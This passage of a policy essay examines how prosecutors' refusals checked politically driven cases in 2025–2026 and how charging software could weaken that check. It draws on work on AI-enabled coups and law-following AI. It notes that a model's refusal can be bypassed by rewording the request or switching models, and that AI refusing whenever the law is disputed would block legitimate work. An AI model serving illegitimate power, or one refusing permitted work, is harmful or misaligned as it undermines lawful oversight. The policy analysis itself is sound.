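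In November 2025, a federal judge, Cameron Currie, ruled that Halligan's appointment was unlawful and dismissed both cases. Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) explains that Currie did not review the substance of the charges. In a passage quoted by CBS News, Currie set aside everything that flowed from the appointment, including the "securing and signing" of Comey's indictment. The unlawful appointment invalidated the indictments because Halligan had acted alone, and they might have survived if a lawfully appointed prosecutor had joined her. If colleagues stayed away because they objected to the cases, their refusal is why the unlawful appointment ended both prosecutions.

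The deadline for charging Comey has since passed, so the department may be unable to bring those charges again, according to Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan's Invalid Appointment*. It could still try again with James. Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments* reports that prosecutors asked other grand juries to approve the charges and failed twice. Grand jurors are hard for a leader to control because they are ordinary citizens with no department jobs to lose.

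The department also appealed. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, argued that she had cured any "paperwork mistake" by signing onto the indictments herself (Burnson, 2026, *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*). At a hearing in September 2026, two of the three appeal judges appeared to agree that the appointment doomed the cases (Law360, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). Despite this serious legal defeat, the department has charged Comey in a separate case with threatening Trump in a social media post of seashells arranged to read "86-47".

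### What refusal achieved and what it cost

More prosecutors left in January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Techdirt's *Prosecutors Flee DOJ After Being Told To Investigate The Murdered Woman* (2026), a fiercely critical article, says they left because they were told to investigate Good instead of the agent.

| Who refused | What they refused to do | What it achieved |
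|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors in New York and Washington, 2025 | Drop the Adams case | Four days' delay, publicity, and perhaps a permanent dismissal |
| US attorney in eastern Virginia, 2025 | Charge James | Some delay, then a replacement whose appointment was legally defective |
| Two grand juries, 2025 | Charge James again | No new indictment |
| Prosecutors in the Good case, 2026 | Investigate Good instead of the agent | Publicity |

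People leave jobs for many reasons, so the two resignations described here do not belong in the table without evidence that the person had declined an instruction. In September 2026, an ally of Trump resigned as head of an investigation into whether former officials had conspired against the president, according to PBS News' *Prosecutor brought in to lead investigation of Trump foes* (2026). The US attorney in Miami, who had been overseeing an investigation into Trump's foes, resigned in November, according to Associated Press' *2 Justice Department officials resign* (2026).

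Refusing may have become slightly safer for junior federal prosecutors. In *Opinion and Order*, Furman (2026) ruled on the firing of Maurene Comey, a New York prosecutor and James Comey's daughter. She had not refused an order, and alleged that the Justice Department fired her because of her father or her perceived politics. Furman held that the department may remove assistant US attorneys only for a reason that serves the efficiency of the service, and only after notice and a chance to respond. He awarded her back pay, but only 15 months after she lost the job, and a delay that long might still worry prosecutors who rely on their salary.

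### Twenty willing lawyers, then three

To prosecute someone, a leader needs people to review the evidence, draft the charges, sign them, and appear before a grand jury and a judge. Software can now do most of the reviewing and drafting. Suppose a leader wants a federal office to charge 40 critics within a month, and each case takes this long:

| Task | Hours per case | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
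| Review the evidence | 60 | Mostly software |
| Draft the charges and supporting memos | 15 | Mostly software |
| Check and sign | 1 | A lawyer |
| Appear before the grand jury and in court | 9 | A lawyer |

If each lawyer works 170 hours in the month, the office needs:

40 × 85 ÷ 170 = 20 lawyers

If software takes over the first two tasks, it needs:

40 × 10 ÷ 170 ≈ 2.4, so 3 lawyers

Suppose the office has 60 lawyers, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to work on these cases. On average, six would be willing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 20 are willing is less than one in a million, while the chance that at least three are willing is about 95%.

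Real lawyers do not decide independently. One person's refusal can encourage others, and the five resignations in Washington came on the same day. Concern for colleagues can also lead a lawyer to comply, as it did when Sullivan signed to spare his. A leader can also recruit from outside the office, which is much easier for three posts than for twenty.

The example also shows the limits of the argument. Halligan obtained two indictments alone, and Bove found enough signatures within a day. A leader who wants to prosecute one enemy needs few lawyers, so software changes little in such a case. It matters more for a campaign against dozens or hundreds of people, where staff time limits how many can be charged. Federal prosecutors have always had to pick their cases, as Jackson pointed out, and software would let a leader pursue many more.

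Replacing most of the lawyers on a case with software would also mean that fewer people see the evidence. Twenty lawyers who read it could notice that it was weak and tell a judge or a reporter. With only three lawyers, a weak case might reach the grand jury without any sceptical person having read the file. The jurors could still refuse to indict, but they mostly hear the prosecutor's side.

The law could restore much of this check by requiring lawyers to read the evidence themselves. In the example, each case would then need 70 hours of a lawyer's time, even if software wrote the first draft:

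40 × 70 ÷ 170 ≈ 16.5, so 17 lawyers

Requiring only a signature would leave the number at three. Requiring someone to read every shop theft case would be wasteful, but it would be reasonable for cases against politicians, journalists, judges and other people a government might want to punish.

Orders to drop cases need even fewer people to carry them out. If an office lets software close weak cases by default, someone could protect an ally by changing a setting before any prosecutor opens the file. Nobody would have to sign a motion or persuade a judge. The office should therefore record who changes such settings and have someone outside the chain of command read a sample of the cases that the software closes.

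### Control without an order

A leader can also use software to influence the prosecutors who stay. Sassoon received a written order, so she knew what she was refusing. A form or a performance score can push prosecutors towards the same result without anyone ordering it.

Central templates do this by setting a default. In the storeroom case, the office's form for theft might open with "charge" already selected. A prosecutor who wanted to drop the case because the foreman had lent out the tools would have to complete a second form and get a supervisor's approval. The prosecutor could still drop it, but charging would take less work.

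Software shared by many prosecutors' offices could spread one template to all of them. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026) describes PROSECUTORbyKarpel as the country's most widely used case-management system for prosecutors. Its maker claims to have served more than 600 offices, and users can generate subpoenas and letters to victims with it. Nothing suggests that the company steers charging decisions. But if such a product also drafted charges, a change to its standard text could affect hundreds of offices that answer to different voters.

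Deviation alerts notify a manager when a prosecutor's decisions differ from the usual pattern. Suppose a prosecution service drops 8% of theft cases, and its software sends an alert whenever a prosecutor drops 10 or more out of 60 in a quarter. Even if 200 prosecutors all judged cases the same way, about 2% of them would trigger an alert by chance, because they had received more weak cases. That is about four prosecutors a quarter, and about 16 would trigger at least one alert in a year.

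Prosecutors who knew this might drop fewer cases to stay safely below the threshold. If each handled 240 cases a year and the rate fell from 8% to 6%, the number of additional people charged would be:

200 × 240 × 0.02 = 960

No superior would have ordered any of those charges, so no prosecutor would have had an order to refuse. Nobody appears to have documented an automatic alert of this kind for declinations. The closest example is the Jiangsu court software that flags unusual sentences.

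Alerts could also help an office identify a prosecutor who drops cases against friends, or who charges one ethnic group more readily than another. The office can keep those benefits by having a reviewer read the files before a manager sees the prosecutor's name, and by setting alerts for unusually low declination rates as well as high ones.

### Case-quality reviews in China

Higher-level procuratorates in China monitor non-prosecution rates. In April 2026, leaders of the Supreme People's Procuratorate discussed the quality of the country's casework in the first quarter. The procuratorate's account of the meeting includes a warning that non-prosecution rates were fairly high for some types of case, and a recommendation to study them and apply the standards for prosecution accurately. Ying, the head of the procuratorate, also called for faster work on quality standards for reviewing arrests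 and prosecutions.

The meeting discussed types of case, not individual prosecutors, and the warning was not an order to charge more people. It is sensible to study an unusually high non-prosecution rate, since local prosecutors may be misreading the law. But a local chief could easily take the warning as a hint to charge more people. On the 2025 figures, each percentage-point drop in the national non-prosecution rate would mean about 17,500 more people charged a year.

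Prosecutors already worry about how reviewers will judge their cases. An April 2026 article on a lecture by Ying describes some who dare to be strict but not lenient. Others fear a negative review if they approve an arrest for a minor crime and the court then gives a light sentence. This fear could protect suspects by discouraging unnecessary arrests, or harm them by encouraging prosecutors to seek heavier sentences to make the arrests look justified.

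Prosecutors evidently still fear a bad evaluation, even though the procuratorate abolished the rankings in 2024. An office that experiments with software scores should not assume that prosecutors will forget them when the experiment ends.

Low numbers of withdrawn prosecutions and acquittals counted as a success at the April meeting. Where leaders also question high rates of non-prosecution, the safest course for a prosecutor is to charge and win. This pressure discourages very weak charges, which is good, but it gives little support to a prosecutor who could win a minor case and thinks the person should not be prosecuted.

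Software can also make prosecutors feel less responsible for the result. Wu and Zhang (2024), in *A Reflection on the Crisis of "De-accountability" in Digital Prosecution*, argue that Chinese rules provide no way to hold anyone accountable for problems such as opaque algorithms, and that it has become harder to establish what a prosecutor is responsible for. They propose giving prosecutors "priority responsibility", which would require them to review and supervise the AI's conclusions. They also want explainable algorithms and clear limits on when a prosecutor is exempt from blame.

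These proposals would probably encourage more careful review, but the exemption should protect reasoned decisions to reject the software's recommendation as well as reasoned decisions to follow it. The Guangzhou prosecutor who criticised Pudong's charging program told the South China Morning Post that most prosecutors did not want computer scientists "meddling" in legal judgments, but they may be more willing to accept the software if it also shields them from blame.

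### Whether refusal is worth protecting

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders who want to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of those people can refuse. If a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader, this check would disappear. The paper is about whole governments and systems much more capable than a charging tool. But prosecutors are among the officials such a leader would need, and automating part of their work is a step toward replacing them.

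A sceptic could reply that refusal is too rare and too weak to matter much. Seven resignations delayed Bove by only a few days, and the Adams case still ended. Most prosecutors who disagree with an order probably carry it out, look for a compromise or quietly move to another job.

The visible refusals may understate the effect, though, because a leader who expects prosecutors to refuse may never give the order, which leaves no record. This resembles the selective labels problem in risk scores, since the only available cases are those in which a leader gave the order anyway. They cannot show how many bad prosecutions the threat of refusal prevented, which could be many or almost none.

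Refusal can also be criticized as undemocratic. Bove told Sassoon that she had no discretion to interpret the Constitution in a way that conflicted with the policies of an elected president. Voters choose a government partly for its policies on crime, and unelected prosecutors could defeat those policies by refusing to carry them out. A local prosecutor can also use this freedom to protect a friend or a violent police officer. Jackson's warning about prosecutors who pick someone they dislike and then look for an offense was about how prosecutors use their own discretion, not about the orders they receive.

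This objection is much stronger against prosecutors who secretly obstruct a policy than against those who resign. Sassoon explained her reasons to the attorney general and gave up her job, which left the Justice Department free to continue and the public able to judge it. Secret obstruction hinders the department and keeps the public from judging the dispute. In Sassoon's case, the department still had to answer to a court because it was asking to drop an existing charge.

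The best argument for software is that uniform rules and good records could expose political charging. James's indictment accused her of misrepresenting how she used a house in Virginia. Suppose an office had applied a published rule to 500 similar mortgage cases and charged nobody unless the loss exceeded $100,000. A charge against a political opponent over a much smaller loss would stand out. Defendants who claim selective prosecution in the United States usually struggle to find comparable cases, since prosecutors hold the files.

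Those records would help only if the leader could not alter or hide them. Sassoon wrote that at a January 2025 meeting with Adams's lawyers, Bove scolded one of her colleagues for taking notes and had the notes collected at the end. An official who controls the software could take its logs just as easily. A court or an independent inspector should hold a copy of the logs, with a record of each change to the rules and who made it.

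A rule can be political even when it is applied uniformly. A leader could set the software to prioritize mortgage fraud by state officials, and it would treat every state official equally. Publishing the rule would reveal that choice, but someone would still have to object to it. Records and human refusal therefore work better together, since a prosecutor who refuses can use the records to explain why.

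### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Another proposal is to build refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Developers would design them to refuse illegal actions, including violations of core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Current language models can read statutes and apply them to new facts, so programmers would not have to write every law as code.

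Software that refuses to fabricate evidence or hide material from the defence could be a real obstacle to a leader who wanted either done. It could also apply the same limit to every case in every office, while individual prosecutors can refuse only the work that reaches them.

The 2025 cases would have been harder for software that refused only clearly illegal acts. Ho criticised the reasons for dropping the Adams case but still dismissed it, so such software might well have drafted the motion. Sassoon relied on professional duties and her own view of the public interest, which go further than most criminal statutes. In Virginia, software could have warned that Halligan's appointment looked doubtful, but judges and government lawyers disagreed about the law. A system that refused whenever the law was disputed would block much legitimate work.

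Software may also lack the information it needs. The file it receives might contain enough evidence for a mortgage fraud charge but nothing about why anyone started looking at the suspect's mortgage. A prosecutor who had watched the president demand the prosecution on social media would know much more about the motive.

A refusal by software is also less public than a prosecutor's and easier to undo. Sassoon's letter reached the press, and her office had to replace her. If a model declines to draft a charge, a supervisor can reword the request, change the settings or switch to another model. An office could make the refusal more useful by sending a record of it to an independent inspector, though it would need to avoid sending too many mistaken refusals.

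Suppliers can set their own limits, as the AI company Anthropic did in a contract with the US Defense Department. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and by the end of February, Trump had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology and the government had called the company a supply chain risk.

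OpenAI then agreed to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement also rules out using its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans. The government could change suppliers quickly, much as Bove found another lawyer to sign, but some limits apparently remained.

A prosecutor's office could face the same question when it buys charging software, although the dispute was not about prosecutors. American law gives prosecutors so much freedom that a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would cover many charges that are legally possible but politically motivated. A stricter contract could address Jackson's concern directly by forbidding, for example, searches of someone's records for an offence before there is any specific allegation against them.

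Limits written into a software contract may not restrain the head of a prosecutor's office, who could renegotiate the contract or buy a different product. They would be safer in a statute, with a court or inspector able to check whether the office had removed them.
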